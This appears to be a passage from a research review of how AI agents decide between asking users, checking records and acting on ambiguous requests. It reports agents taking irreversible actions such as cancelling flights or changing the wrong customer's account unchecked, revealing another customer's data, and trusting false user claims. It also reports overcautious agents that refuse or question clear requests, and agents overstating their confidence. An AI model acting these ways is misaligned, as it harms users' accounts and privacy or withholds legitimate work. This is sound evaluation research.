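One possibility is that the passages settle what the user meant. A model that doesn't recognize the name of a television series may ask which series the user means, but it has no reason to ask once the passages show that only one series has that name. This would explain why Haiku nearly stopped asking about unambiguous questions. The judgments also suggest that models made some use of the passages' content. With passages, nine of the ten models got better at telling ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones. Haiku called ambiguous questions ambiguous more often than it did unambiguous ones, by 7 percentage points without passages and 25 with them.

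But passages about *Annie* can't show which version the user was thinking of, so this explanation doesn't justify asking less about questions that remain ambiguous. The text may instead make one reading prominent. If most passages describe the 1982 film, a model may name its star without considering the other versions. DiscoBench offers some support for this, since agents often caught false details more easily than descriptions that fit several things. A search for a false detail finds no match, but a search for an ambiguous description returns something plausible.

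The content of retrieved text also matters when a question has no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), six models declined to answer such questions only 16% to 20% of the time when everything they had retrieved seemed to support an answer, but 89% to 99% of the time when all of it suggested there was none. However, the evidence for each question depended on what the searches returned, so the questions in the two groups may also have differed.

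Su and Cardie prefer a third explanation, that the mere presence of passages signals to models that the question is answerable. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports a similar pattern. Models abstained less often when given additional text, and they often answered wrongly when that text was insufficient. But such a signal alone would not easily explain why passages helped nine models distinguish the two groups of questions.

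Su and Cardie's design can partly separate the first explanation from the other two, prominence and the signal that an answer is expected, because human annotators had labeled which questions were ambiguous. It can't separate those two from each other, because every passage came from a search for the question and could have had both effects. Researchers could compare unrelated passages, passages about one reading, and passages that cover every reading equally. If unrelated passages reduced clarifying questions as much as the other passages did, the signal would be the better explanation. Prominence would be the better explanation if only passages about one reading reduced them.

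*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) shows that such a test is practical. The study gave small models the same questions with five passages each time, varied whether the evidence in the passages was supportive, degraded, missing or misleading, and measured whether the models abstained. The same method would work for clarifying questions if the passages differed only in which interpretations of the question they covered.

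## When records contradict the request or fail to settle it

DiscoBench makes questions ambiguous by changing their wording. The same wording can also be clear or ambiguous depending on what the records contain. If a user tells an agent, "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva," and the database holds one reservation under that name, the request is clear. If it holds two, the agent can't know which one the user meant.

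This case involves uncertainty about both the environment and the user's goal. A good search can settle how many reservations match, but the agent has to ask which one the user wants to cancel. That question arises only because more than one reservation matches, so an agent that never finds the second has no reason to ask and may cancel the wrong flight.

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 16 requests of this kind. They kept the requested action the same and varied how many records matched and how much of this the search tool revealed. Further experiments also varied what the user claimed about the records. The agent could search, open a record, and take one irreversible action. Its instructions described only its role, such as travel assistant. The researchers ran 36 earlier agents, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, five times on each request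 in each condition. They ran three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on some conditions.

### The look-or-ask standard

The researchers judge agents by a standard from presupposition theory, the part of linguistics that studies what speakers take for granted. The request about Sophia Silva presupposes that exactly one reservation fits. A listener normally accepts such a presupposition unless someone objects, and for an agent, a search result can serve as the objection.

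Under the standard, an agent may act only if, for each claim behind the request, it has verified the claim, the user has answered a question about it, or the agent discloses its doubt while the action can still be undone. The agent can verify that there is only one reservation, for example, with a search that returns every match. The user can answer by picking a reservation or by telling the agent to go ahead regardless. To disclose a doubt, the agent could cancel one reservation and immediately mention the other.

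This standard is stricter than the value-of-information rule because the agent must look or ask however unlikely a second match is. In the flight example, a wrong booking has a loss of 100 and a question has a loss of 5. Suppose the search tool returns only one match, 2% of customers share a name with another customer, and the agent picks the wrong customer half the time when a name is shared. Acting without asking then has an average loss of 1, so the agent should act under the value-of-information rule but must still ask under the standard. If cancelling a stranger's flight had a loss of 1,000, the average would be 10 and the agent would have to ask under both. The standard therefore makes most sense for actions that do serious harm when they go wrong.

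### Why identical lookups lead to identical behavior

If an agent's lookups return the same results whether a user has one matching record or two, the agent can't act less often when there are two. It chooses its first step from its instructions and the request, which are the same in both cases. If the first lookup returns the same result, the agent also has the same information when it chooses its second step, and this continues until it asks the user something. It can ask every time, but then it also asks users who have only one matching record.

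Zhao and colleagues also prove a version for lookups that are merely similar:

$$|\alpha_1 - \alpha_2| \le d$$

Here *α*₁ and *α*₂ are the probabilities that the agent acts before asking anything when there are one and two matching records, respectively. The distance *d* measures how differently the agent's runs unfold up to that point in the two cases. It is the largest difference in probability for any set of possible transcripts. For example, if the search reveals the second reservation in one run out of ten and otherwise returns the same results as with one reservation, *α*₁ and *α*₂ can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

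The same reasoning applies to safeguards such as a warning in the prompt or a program that reviews each action before it happens. If the lookups are identical in both cases, these safeguards will reduce how often the agent acts by the same amount in each. To tell the cases apart, the agent needs either an answer from the user or a lookup that reveals the second record.

### Listed, counted and hidden records

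The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent carried out the action.

| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| The first of two, with this limit stated in the tool's description | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
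| The first of two, with a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both records | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When nothing signaled a second record, even the newest models nearly always acted, as the proof predicts. This result is due more to the search tool than to the agents, because the tool had the same description as one that returns every match.

The difference between a count and a listing is harder to justify, because both show that two reservations fit. The earlier agents acted in 54% of runs after a count and 20% after a listing. In a separate test, most of them could report the correct number when asked. Some mentioned the count in their reasoning before acting, and MiniMax M2 did this in at least 85% of the runs in which it acted.

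After a count, agents needed one more search to reach the second record. The earlier agents opened it in 30% of runs. They acted in 8% of the runs where they opened it and in 74% of the runs where they didn't. This doesn't prove that opening the record stopped them, because a cautious agent might be more likely both to open it and to hold back. But when the researchers compared runs of the same agent on the same request, the difference was still 48 percentage points on average.

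The newest models opened the second record every time. For example, Opus 5.5 gave the route, date and fare of both reservations and asked which one to cancel. This is good evidence that these models respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty. Given the same request, they acted when one record matched, looked for another when a count indicated there was one, and asked when they had seen that both fit. But the two records fit equally well in every task, so opening the second one never showed which one the user meant. If the agent found that one of Silva's flights had already departed, it should probably cancel the other without asking, but the experiment doesn't show whether these models would.

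A note that other records might match led the newest models to ask a clarifying question in most runs. They did so even when only one record existed, because the search tool gave them no way to check for others. The standard requires these questions, but users with a single reservation would find them unnecessary.

Some earlier agents asked unnecessary questions even when the search had settled everything. Mistral Large 3 acted on only 8% of clear requests and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23%, which lowers the averages in the table. Among 18 agents that reliably acted on clear requests, the rate of acting was 97% when the search returned one record, 65% when it gave a count of two, and 24% when it listed both records.

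Some agents also acted even when both records were listed, and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 98% of such runs. A small change to the request made the problem more common. When the user first asked to cancel another customer's only reservation and then added, "Also, cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva," 29 of the 36 agents acted on the second part in at least a third of runs. In 87% of the runs where agents did so, they acted on both matching records.

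### Reasoning effort and added instructions

More reasoning helped when there was relevant information to find. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b opened the counted record in 8% of runs and acted in 95%. At high effort, it opened the record in 95% and acted in 3%. It still acted in 96% of runs when only one record matched, so the extra reasoning had made it more selective about when to act rather than more reluctant overall.

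The researchers also tried adding an instruction to the prompt. It told the agent to act only within what the user's words authorized. If several records fit, none fit, or a record contradicted the user, the agent was to report the problem and ask. This reduced the earlier agents' rate of acting after a count from 54% to 9%, but acting on clear requests also fell, from 80% to about 45% on average. Seven agents used the instruction selectively, while 16 mostly stopped acting even when one record matched. When the search hid the second record, each agent's rate of acting with the instruction differed by no more than 9 percentage points between the one-record and two-record cases.

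*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) reports a similar drawback in a small test of 60 tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when several people have that name. Agents that had to act chose the wrong person or record in 24% to 26% of runs. Rules that blocked action until the agent had confidently identified its target eliminated these errors, but task completion fell from about 74% to 26–32%. Only about 8% of the tasks were truly ambiguous, yet in at least 60% of runs, agents under these rules stopped even though the available information identified one target. The paper still reports no over-asking, because it counts unnecessary questions only in tasks with a single plausible candidate.

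Zhao and colleagues tested disclosure by giving 13 earlier agents a tool that could undo the action. Agents that had previously held back acted more often but rarely disclosed the doubt. Of the 12 that acted after a count, 11 mentioned the other record in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

### When the user is wrong about the records

Users often add a reason to a request, such as "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." The reason is a claim about the environment that the agent can check. Zhao and colleagues gave 31 of the earlier agents 16 requests of this kind, with and without the claim. The claim was true in half of the runs, and in the other half the record had one item attached, such as a file in the folder. They also added "There is only one" to the requests that could match two records. The percentages below are for agents that reliably acted when the claim was true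 or only one record matched.

| What the records showed | Acted without the claim | Acted with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **"It is empty" (27 agents)** | | |
| The claim was true | 83% | 95% |
| False, one item counted | 67% | 28% |
| False, one item listed | 69% | 29% |
| **"There is only one" (18 agents)** | | |
| The claim was true | 97% | 98% |
| False, second record counted | 65% | 78% |
| False, second record listed | 24% | 33% |

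Claiming that a record was empty made agents more careful when the claim was false and more willing to act when it was true. They also opened the attached item more often, in 42% of runs with a false claim and a count, compared with 13% without the claim.

However, the 67% should not count as an error rate, because someone who asks an agent to delete a folder may know that it contains a file. If she says the folder is empty when it isn't, she is either mistaken about its contents or means a different folder, so the file again creates doubt about what she wants.

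The claim "There is only one" had the opposite effect, most strongly on GLM-4.7. With the claim, the share of runs in which it opened the counted record fell from 79% to 5%, and the share in which it acted rose from 9% to 95%. A few agents became more cautious, and across all 31 the average rise in acting after a count was 7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The three newest models never acted on either false claim.

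Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier agents check a user's claim against the record they are about to change, but trust the user about other records unless those records are in view. Moving the count onto the record itself made little difference. When the user's claim was included, agents still acted 34 percentage points more often after a count than after a listing.

Another possible explanation is that a file in the folder to be deleted definitely contradicts the user's claim, while the first of two reservations may be the one the user wanted to cancel. An agent that weighed the chance of error would act more often in the second case. The experiments don't separate these explanations, but a 50% chance of cancelling the wrong flight would still justify a question under most plausible assumptions about the harm of a wrong cancellation and the inconvenience of being asked.

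Users can also mislead agents about how to do a task. In *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025) had the user make a plausible but wrong claim about which function to call. Eleven open models called the suggested function in 36.3% of cases when the user sounded confident and 27.7% when the user sounded unsure. The models also followed wrong hints in a tool's output in 27.8% of cases, although this test covered only functions that change data. An agent therefore can't resolve every disagreement by believing the tool over the user.

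Sometimes the records contradict each other. In one task from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. The file's metadata gives the year as 2024, but the official register gives 2025. The benchmark has 263 matched pairs of tasks, in which one version is sound and the other has a problem that should make the agent refuse or ask. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight kinds of problem. The 17 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, handled both versions correctly in only 28% of pairs of this kind on average.

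Among tasks whose problem appeared only in tool results, 74% of failures came after the agent had received the result that should have stopped it. In one travel task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. These tasks usually take more steps than deleting a folder, which may be why agents stopped less reliably when they met contradictions. The scores don't show how often the agents would have asked the user, because a refusal also counted as correct.

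### Two customers with the same name

In τ-bench's retail tasks, an agent can look up a customer's account by name and zip code, but the lookup returns only the first match. No two customers in the original data share both details. Zhao and colleagues changed 87 tasks by adding a second customer with the same name and zip code but a different street, email address and set of orders. They ran thirteen earlier agents on these tasks with a simulated user. In one version, the user could also give her street address if the agent asked.

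In these tasks, the customer clearly wants a change to her own order, but the agent doesn't know which account is hers, which is a user-held fact. A good lookup would reveal two accounts, and asking about her address would identify the right one.

The table shows the results for the customer who could give her street.

| What the lookup returned | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
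|---|---|---|---|
| The account, with no second customer in the data | — | — | 66.0% |
| The first match, which was the wrong customer | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| The first match, which was the right customer | 0% | 0% | 65.0% |
| Both matches | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Both matches, with house numbers partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| No account until the customer's street matched | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

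When the original lookup returned the wrong customer, agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whether it was the right one. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 18 of 80 conversations in a version where the customer's instructions gave no street for identification. More reasoning didn't reliably help the open-weight models tested, since the lookup still didn't show the second account. The added instruction that had worked well after a count also did little here, reducing unquestioned changes to the wrong account from 211 to 189 in 1,131 conversations.

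Returning both matches eliminated most of these errors, but agents then read both profiles and often revealed the other customer's details. Hiding part of each house number reduced this problem but created a smaller one. In 64% of the conversations the researchers could check, the agent mentioned the other customer's street name, typically while asking the user to choose between the addresses.

The street check worked best. If two customers matched, the tool returned an error requesting a street address. The agent then asked the customer for hers, and the tool returned an account only if the street matched. This design makes changes to the wrong account impossible if the customer is truthful and knows her street, so the useful experimental result is that agents completed as many tasks as they did with only one customer in the data.

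The check both told the agent what to ask and withheld the two accounts until the agent had the answer. The researchers didn't test whether agents would do as well if the tool returned both accounts and the prompt told them to ask for the street. Anyone who knows a customer's street could pass the check, so a real shop would still need to verify the customer's identity.

Asking a question did not always keep the agent from changing the wrong account. In the version where the customer had no street to give, the lookup that returned both accounts still led to 86 such changes, and the agent had asked about the account before 67 of them. Before 36 of the 86, the user had only confirmed the agent's choice. The simulated customer didn't know her own email address and often picked one the agent had listed, a mistake real customers would probably make less often. Still, a clarifying question can't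 prevent an error unless the user knows something that distinguishes the candidates.

Zhao and colleagues used a language model to examine the code of 418 lookup tools and see how often they leave out records without indicating it. Outside benchmarks, about 40% of the tools that limited their results gave no sign that more existed. Nearly all of these returned at least ten records, so two customers with the same name would usually both appear. Only four of the 418 clearly returned just the first of several matches, and three of those came from benchmarks. The two-customer test therefore shows what can go wrong, but not how often it happens in practice.

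Long lists are a more common risk. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a test of workplace agents, describes a search tool that is documented as returning at most five results. When the tool returned five calendar events, the model treated them as the complete list. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) searched the logs of one widely connected tool service and found no case of an agent requesting the next part of a cut-off result. They did not check whether this held elsewhere. The newest models in the reservation experiment always requested the second record, perhaps because they are more careful, or because the count was two, so only one record was left to read.

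## A separate score for how unclear the request is

An agent can report how confident it is at each step and stop when its confidence is low. But a single confidence score doesn't distinguish uncertainty about the environment from uncertainty about what the user wants. Suppose a shopping agent reports a confidence of 0.4 in its next click. The store may have two hundred similar shirts, in which case the agent should keep comparing them. Or the user may have written only "find me a shirt", in which case it should ask about size and color.

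Matsnev therefore has the agent report two numbers. Action confidence, *c*, is how confident the agent is that its next action will bring the task closer to completion. Request uncertainty, *u*, is its estimate of how much the user left out. Kirchhof and colleagues, who doubted that the aleatoric and epistemic labels suit agents, had called for treating incomplete requests separately, and Matsnev's approach is one attempt to do that.

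### How the two scores work

The method needs no training and no access to the inside of the model. A prompt makes the model go through the same sequence at every step:

1. It reasons about the goal, what it currently sees, and the record of earlier steps.
2. It rates *u* between 0 and 1 and explains the rating. A rating of 0 means that the request has exactly one correct solution. At 0.5, the request leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has an unstated preference. At 1, critical details are missing and many readings are equally valid.
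3. It chooses an action. If *u* is 0.5 or higher, the action must be a request for clarification.
4. It rates *c* between 0 and 1 and explains that rating too.
5. Both ratings and both explanations go into the record for the next step.

Suppose a user asks an agent to "find me a shirt" (the ratings here are invented). The request gives no size, color or material, so the model rates *u* at 1 and has to ask. The user answers that they want a black cotton shirt in size large for under $40, and *u* falls to 0. A search then returns forty black shirts, many with listings that don't mention the material. The model may now rate *c* at only 0.4, but *u* is still 0, so the agent opens the product pages instead of asking again.

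The rule in step 3 is meant to close the gap that Su and Cardie found between judging a question ambiguous and asking about it. But it doesn't account for how serious a wrong guess would be, so one open preference triggers a question whether the mistake would be a slightly different blue or a nonrefundable ticket. *u* also doesn't depend on who has the missing detail. If a request leaves out the user's shirt size, the rule makes the agent ask for it even when the agent could look it up in her order history.

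### When the agents asked

For the underspecified half of the shopping tasks, Matsnev removed words such as "black" and "leather" but kept the type of product and the price limit. In the household tasks, which take place in a text simulation, he removed either the object or its destination, leaving requests such as "put a mug somewhere". The agent asks for clarification by issuing a single command, and the program reveals the complete request. Because the agent doesn't write a question, the tests measure when it asks but not how well it can word a question.

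Five models attempted 100 tasks from each set with each of three methods. Two of the methods were baselines, which used a single confidence score per step and a general instruction to ask for clarification if the goal was ambiguous. The simpler baseline discarded each score after the step, while the other kept the scores in its record.

On household tasks, the average F1 score for asking was 0.39 with the simpler baseline, 0.50 with the baseline that kept its scores, and 0.68 with the two-score method, which is 73% higher than the simpler baseline. (F1 combines precision and recall, as Ask-F1 does for HiL-Bench.) An agent that asked about every task would have an F1 of 0.67, so these averages are hard to interpret alone. The table therefore also shows how often agents asked when details were missing and when the request was complete. The rates for complete requests were calculated from the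 published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Tasks | Model | Simplest baseline: asked if details missing / if complete | Two scores: asked if details missing / if complete | F1, baseline | F1, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-5.1 | 9% / 28% | 11% / 26% | 0.125 | 0.151 |
| Shopping | DeepSeek V3.2 | 10% / 62% | 70% / 58% | 0.116 | 0.614 |
| Shopping | GLM-4.7 | 30% / 19% | 83% / 39% | 0.405 | 0.756 |
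| Shopping | Qwen3.5-35B | 6% / 57% | 51% / 51% | 0.074 | 0.505 |
| Shopping | GPT-OSS-120B | 15% / 79% | 26% / 84% | 0.165 | 0.250 |
| Household | GPT-5.1 | 26% / 15% | 48% / 3% | 0.367 | 0.638 |
| Household | DeepSeek V3.2 | 90% / 39% | 93% / 66% | 0.771 | 0.722 |
| Household | GLM-4.7 | 5% / 0% | 61% / 23% | 0.087 | 0.667 |
| Household | Qwen3.5-35B | 30% / 14% | 74% / 49% | 0.433 | 0.639 |
| Household | GPT-OSS-120B | 20% / 17% | 73% / 30% | 0.299 | 0.722 |

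On household tasks, the two scores helped agents distinguish incomplete requests from complete ones. The average difference between how often agents asked about each kind rose from 17 percentage points to 36. DeepSeek was the exception, since it asked about more of the complete requests than before and hardly any more of the incomplete ones.

The shopping results are much worse. With the baseline, four of the five models asked more often when the request was complete than when details were missing. The two-score method corrected this for DeepSeek and removed the difference for Qwen, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B still asked more often about complete requests. GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5% of the incomplete ones. GLM-4.7 was the only model that clearly did well, and the only one with a higher F1 than an agent that always asks.

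It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from having two scores. The new prompt includes advice to be "meticulous" and to consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option. The baseline prompts contain neither this advice nor a rule that requires the model to ask a question. Matsnev didn't test a single-score agent with the same advice, which would be a fairer comparison.

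The threshold of 0.5 doesn't suit every model either. When Matsnev raised it to 0.75, GPT-5.1's recall on household tasks fell from 48% to 4%, while DeepSeek's F1 rose from 0.722 to 0.878, above both baselines. On average, 0.25 was slightly better than 0.5 on both sets of tasks. A developer would need tasks already labeled as clear or unclear to find the right threshold for a given model.

### What the extra score costs

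Matsnev also ran all three methods on the original shopping and household tasks and on REAL, a set of tasks on simulated websites. Across these five test sets and the five models, the mean success rate fell from 28.6% with the simplest baseline to 27.8% with the second and 27.0% with two scores. GPT-5.1's success on REAL, for example, fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev calls this decline "capability dilution". In the runs he read that failed with two scores but succeeded with the simplest baseline, the models discussed at length whether the goal was complete, then justified their action only briefly.

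The drop in the average is weaker evidence than it seems that using two scores generally lowers success. DeepSeek's success on the household tasks with missing details fell from 54.0% to 22.9%, which accounts for about three-quarters of that drop. On REAL, DeepSeek rose from 1.9% to 13.0% with two scores, and GLM-4.7 rose from 0% to 13.0%.

DeepSeek's success rate probably fell with the two-score method, though the size of the drop is uncertain. The published percentages fit 34 successes in 63 tasks for the baseline and 19 in 83 for the two-score method, so many of the 100 runs apparently went unscored. If the baseline had been scored on 20 more tasks and failed them all, its success rate would still have been 41%, compared with 23% for the two-score method. Needless questions may have contributed to the drop, since DeepSeek asked questions on about two-thirds of the requests that were already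 complete.

GPT-5.1's stated confidence, *c*, exceeded its success rate in every test set and with all three methods, by an average of 0.24 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. Matsnev suggests this is because a model that has already chosen an action tends to justify it. On the original shopping tasks with the two-score method, GPT-5.1's final confidence was still higher in a successful run than in a failed one about 90% of the time. A developer could therefore use *c* to pick out runs that need checking, but not as a probability when calculating whether a question is worth asking.

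### Does request uncertainty depend only on the request?

A separate *u* is meant to stay low when a task is hard but clear. Matsnev varied the request but did not independently vary how uncertain the environment was, so the study can't show whether *u* does this.

In the shopping tasks, removing details from a request also made it easier to fulfill, because any shirt under $40 is easier to find than a black cotton one in size large. This may be why so many agents asked more questions when the request was complete, since an agent that can't find the exact product might ask for help. If so, their questions came from uncertainty about what the store had rather than about what the user wanted.

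The results on the original shopping tasks, which had no details removed, are consistent with this. For all five models, *u* tended to reach a higher peak in failed runs than in successful ones, although it should have had little to do with success if it depended only on the request. In pairs of one successful and one failed run, the successful run had the higher peak only 20% to 42% of the time, depending on the model, where 50% would mean no relationship. For four of the five models, the first rating, which the model gives before it has searched, was less closely related to failure than the peak was, as one would expect if *u* rises when a search goes badly. On the original household tasks, the successful run had the higher peak 40% to 54% of the time, so there was little relationship.

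The shopping result has other possible explanations. Some of the original requests may be vague by accident, failed runs may be longer and so give *u* more chances to peak, and having to ask a question may have caused some runs to fail. Researchers could test the scores more directly by giving the same shirt request with and without the size, in one store where the right shirt is the first result and in another where it is on the fifth page. If the scores work as intended, *u* should change with the request and *c* with the store.

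A model's knowledge can also affect how ambiguous a request seems. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film, but a model with information about only the later film can't identify both answers. To estimate a model's knowledge of the valid answers, they have it list candidates, write a more specific question for each one, and check that it gives the same answer again. Larger models generally recovered more of the valid answers, but even the best one found far fewer than exist. A model can therefore give a *u* of 0 either because the request is clear or because it lacks information about the alternatives. An agent with a search tool may find those alternatives later, which is a good reason to rate *u* at every step instead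 of only at the start.

In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that could be ambiguous, beyond the model's knowledge, or both. Six models answered 1,832 general-knowledge questions from memory, 58.5% of them ambiguous. Each model first generated ten answers to a question, then read them and decided whether to answer, ask the user, or decline. It was supposed to ask if the ten answers addressed different readings of the question, and to decline if they gave inconsistent facts.

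When Qwen3-14B read the ten answers, its accuracy on the questions it didn't decline rose from 40% to between 59% and 64%, depending on the prompt. With a prompt that offered the same three choices without the ten answers, its accuracy was only 43%. But most of Qwen's gain came from declining questions. Clarification alone could have done little for the smaller Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy rose only from 33.1% to 33.7% when it received the unambiguous version of each question, compared with a rise from 59.1% to 68.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Baan and colleagues report that telling when to clarify from when to decline "remains challenging", which is some reason to doubt that a model can separate the two sources of uncertainty just because a prompt provides a separate score for each.

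### Calculating the uncertainty from the tools

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE-Agent, which calculates uncertainty from the parameters left blank in a tool call rather than asking the model to rate the request. A flight-booking tool, for instance, has parameters for the date, the route and the travel class, and the class can only be economy, business or first.

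The language model first proposes possible tool calls and leaves blank what it doesn't know. SAGE-Agent gives each parameter a probability of 1 if the model has filled it in, 1/*n* if it is blank and has *n* possible values, and 0.0001 if the possibilities are unlimited. It multiplies these together to get a weight for each proposed call, then scales the weights so that they sum to 1. The model also writes several candidate questions, each about particular parameters, and SAGE-Agent scores each question *q*:

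$$\text{score}(q)=\Big[\sum_{m}\max_{i\in C_m}\pi_i-\max_i \pi_i\Big]-\lambda\sum_{a\in A(q)} n_a$$

Here π*ᵢ* is the probability of call *i*, and each group *Cₘ* contains the calls that remain possible after one of the answers. The part in brackets is the expected increase in the agent's probability of choosing the right call once it hears the answer. The last part is a penalty for repeated questions. It is the number of times the agent has already asked about each parameter *a* that the question covers, added up and multiplied by λ, which Suri and colleagues set to 0.5. The agent asks the question with the highest score, unless that score is less than a tenth of the probability of the most likely call.

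Suppose a traveler specifies everything except the class, and the model proposes one booking in each of the three classes, each with a probability of 1/3. Asking about the class would raise the chance of a correct booking from 1/3 to 1, a benefit of 2/3. The agent asks, because it hasn't asked before and the penalty for asking is therefore zero. If the traveler replies "not business", two bookings remain, each with a probability of 1/2. A second question would have a benefit of 1/2, but the penalty is now also 1/2, so its score is zero and the agent picks one of the two bookings without asking again.

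The cost term therefore prevents repetition but doesn't represent the user's time, since it is zero for the first question about anything. Equal probabilities are another simplification. If 95% of travelers who don't mention a class want economy, the agent should usually book economy, but the formula treats first class as equally likely.

In some ways the method handles facts about the environment better than a rating of the request would. The possible values of a parameter depend on the current state of the task, such as which files are in a folder or which credit cards the traveler has registered. If the traveler has registered only one card, the card parameter has one possible value, with probability 1, so asking about it has no benefit.

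In the version published in 2026, Suri and colleagues describe the method as "cleanly separating" uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's predictions. This separation depends on the model leaving a value blank when the user hasn't specified it. If the model guesses "economy", SAGE-Agent treats that value as certain and has no reason to ask about it. Uncertainty in the model's predictions is also different from uncertainty about the environment.

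### ClarifyBench

To test the system, Suri and colleagues built ClarifyBench, which covers documents, vehicle controls, stock trading, travel and files. It has 241 explicit requests, 213 ambiguous ones and 198 infeasible ones, such as a request to open a file that doesn't exist. A simulated user answers questions and makes follow-up requests. Coverage is the share of tool calls that the agent makes with the correct parameters.

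The table shows results with GPT-4o. Of the four baselines, the basic agent simply has a tool for asking questions. ProCOT reasons about possible ambiguities before it acts, Active Task Disambiguation generates many possible solutions and measures how much they vary, and the domain-aware agent sees the allowed values of each parameter in its prompt.

| Method | Coverage, ambiguous requests | Questions per task: ambiguous | Explicit | Infeasible |
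|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 42.9% | 2.68 | 2.15 | 2.21 |
| ProCOT | 54.3% | 2.07 | 2.14 | 2.43 |
| Active Task Disambiguation | 45.6% | 3.42 | 2.94 | 2.63 |
| Domain-aware agent | 55.7% | 2.56 | 2.10 | 2.03 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 1.08 | 1.26 |

Suri and colleagues summarize this as 7% to 39% higher coverage with 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. The coverage gains are relative and equal 4 to 17 percentage points. Much of SAGE-Agent's lead over the basic agent seems to come from knowing the allowed values, because the domain-aware agent has most of the same lead without any calculation. The reduction in questions is more impressive, since SAGE-Agent asked the fewest in every category and still had the highest coverage.

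However, SAGE-Agent asked almost as many questions about explicit requests as about ambiguous ones. The paper describes 1.08 questions per explicit task as approaching the ideal of zero, but that is still about one needless question per task. It asked fewer questions than the other agents about both kinds of request, and was only slightly better than them at asking more when something was missing.

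The infeasible requests involve the environment, because the obstacle is often a missing file or an insufficient balance. SAGE-Agent again asked questions about as often as it did on other requests. The infeasible requests are not matched with the ambiguous ones, and the scores don't show whether the agent asked about something it could have checked itself.

### Training the distinction into a model

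Matsnev thinks relying on prompts limits how well this approach can work, because the model has to solve the task and rate its uncertainty in the same stretch of reasoning. He argues for training models to distinguish a difficult task from an unclear goal, and cites an experiment by Suri and colleagues as evidence that this could work.

The experiment used When2Call, a set of examples in which a model must call a tool, ask a question, decline, or answer directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was rewarded for choosing the right type of action. In the modified version, Suri and colleagues multiplied this reward by the calculated certainty if the model called a tool, and by one minus the certainty if it asked a question. If only the travel class is missing, the certainty is 1/3, so a correct question earns two-thirds of the reward, and if nothing is missing, the certainty is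 1 and a question earns nothing.

A model with 3 billion parameters chose the right action 36.5% of the time before training, 55.0% after training with the ordinary reward and 65.2% after training with the modified reward. The weighting by certainty therefore added about 10 of the 29 points. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the corresponding figures were 36.7%, 45.1% and 62.9%.

These results come from the best of three training runs and apply only when the model wrote its reply freely. When the researchers compared the probabilities that the smaller model assigned to fixed options, it scored 34.5% before training, 38.4% with the ordinary reward and 35.9% with the modified one. Accuracy also covers all four actions, so part of the gain may come from better decisions about when to decline.

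Another approach is to find where a model already represents ambiguity. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, compared models' internal activity on ambiguous sentences and on clear rewrites of them. The average difference gave them a direction in that activity. Adding this direction to the activity of Llama 3.3 70B made the model describe a question about the birth of the "current Dalai Lama" as slightly ambiguous, and subtracting it made the model call the question unambiguous. On average, the effect was weak, though stronger for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones.

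Nikas and colleagues then fine-tuned models while penalizing changes to their internal activity outside these directions. Afterwards, the models' confidence matched their accuracy much more closely, mainly because they were less overconfident, and they answered about as many questions correctly as before. This training might reduce the inflated confidence that Matsnev found, but the experiments measured confidence only in answers to single questions, and none of the models had to decide whether to ask a user anything.

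## Choosing between asking the user and checking with tools

The two-score method and SAGE-Agent help an agent decide whether to ask the user something, but not whether to look it up instead. PROUR, a system from September 2026, makes both decisions. At each step of a customer-service task, it sends a question to the user, sends a question to a separate model with read-only tools, or lets the agent proceed.

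Its developers first estimated how often each source has the answer. They split records of agents working on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks into steps, each a reply or a tool call. GPT-5.5 labeled each step as having "user-side" uncertainty, "world-side" uncertainty or none, given the task's instructions, the recent conversation, the correct actions and any tool result that immediately followed. The developers checked and corrected these labels, then sorted the 19,022 uncertain steps into nine classes.

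| What was uncertain | Steps | Share | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which customer, order or reservation is involved | 6,438 | 33.8% | World |
| What a record currently contains | 3,880 | 20.4% | World |
| Whether a tool call has the right details | 2,356 | 12.4% | World |
| What the user wants or prefers | 2,075 | 10.9% | User |
| Whether a calculation is correct | 1,751 | 9.2% | World |
| Whether the agent has carried out its whole plan | 1,243 | 6.5% | World |
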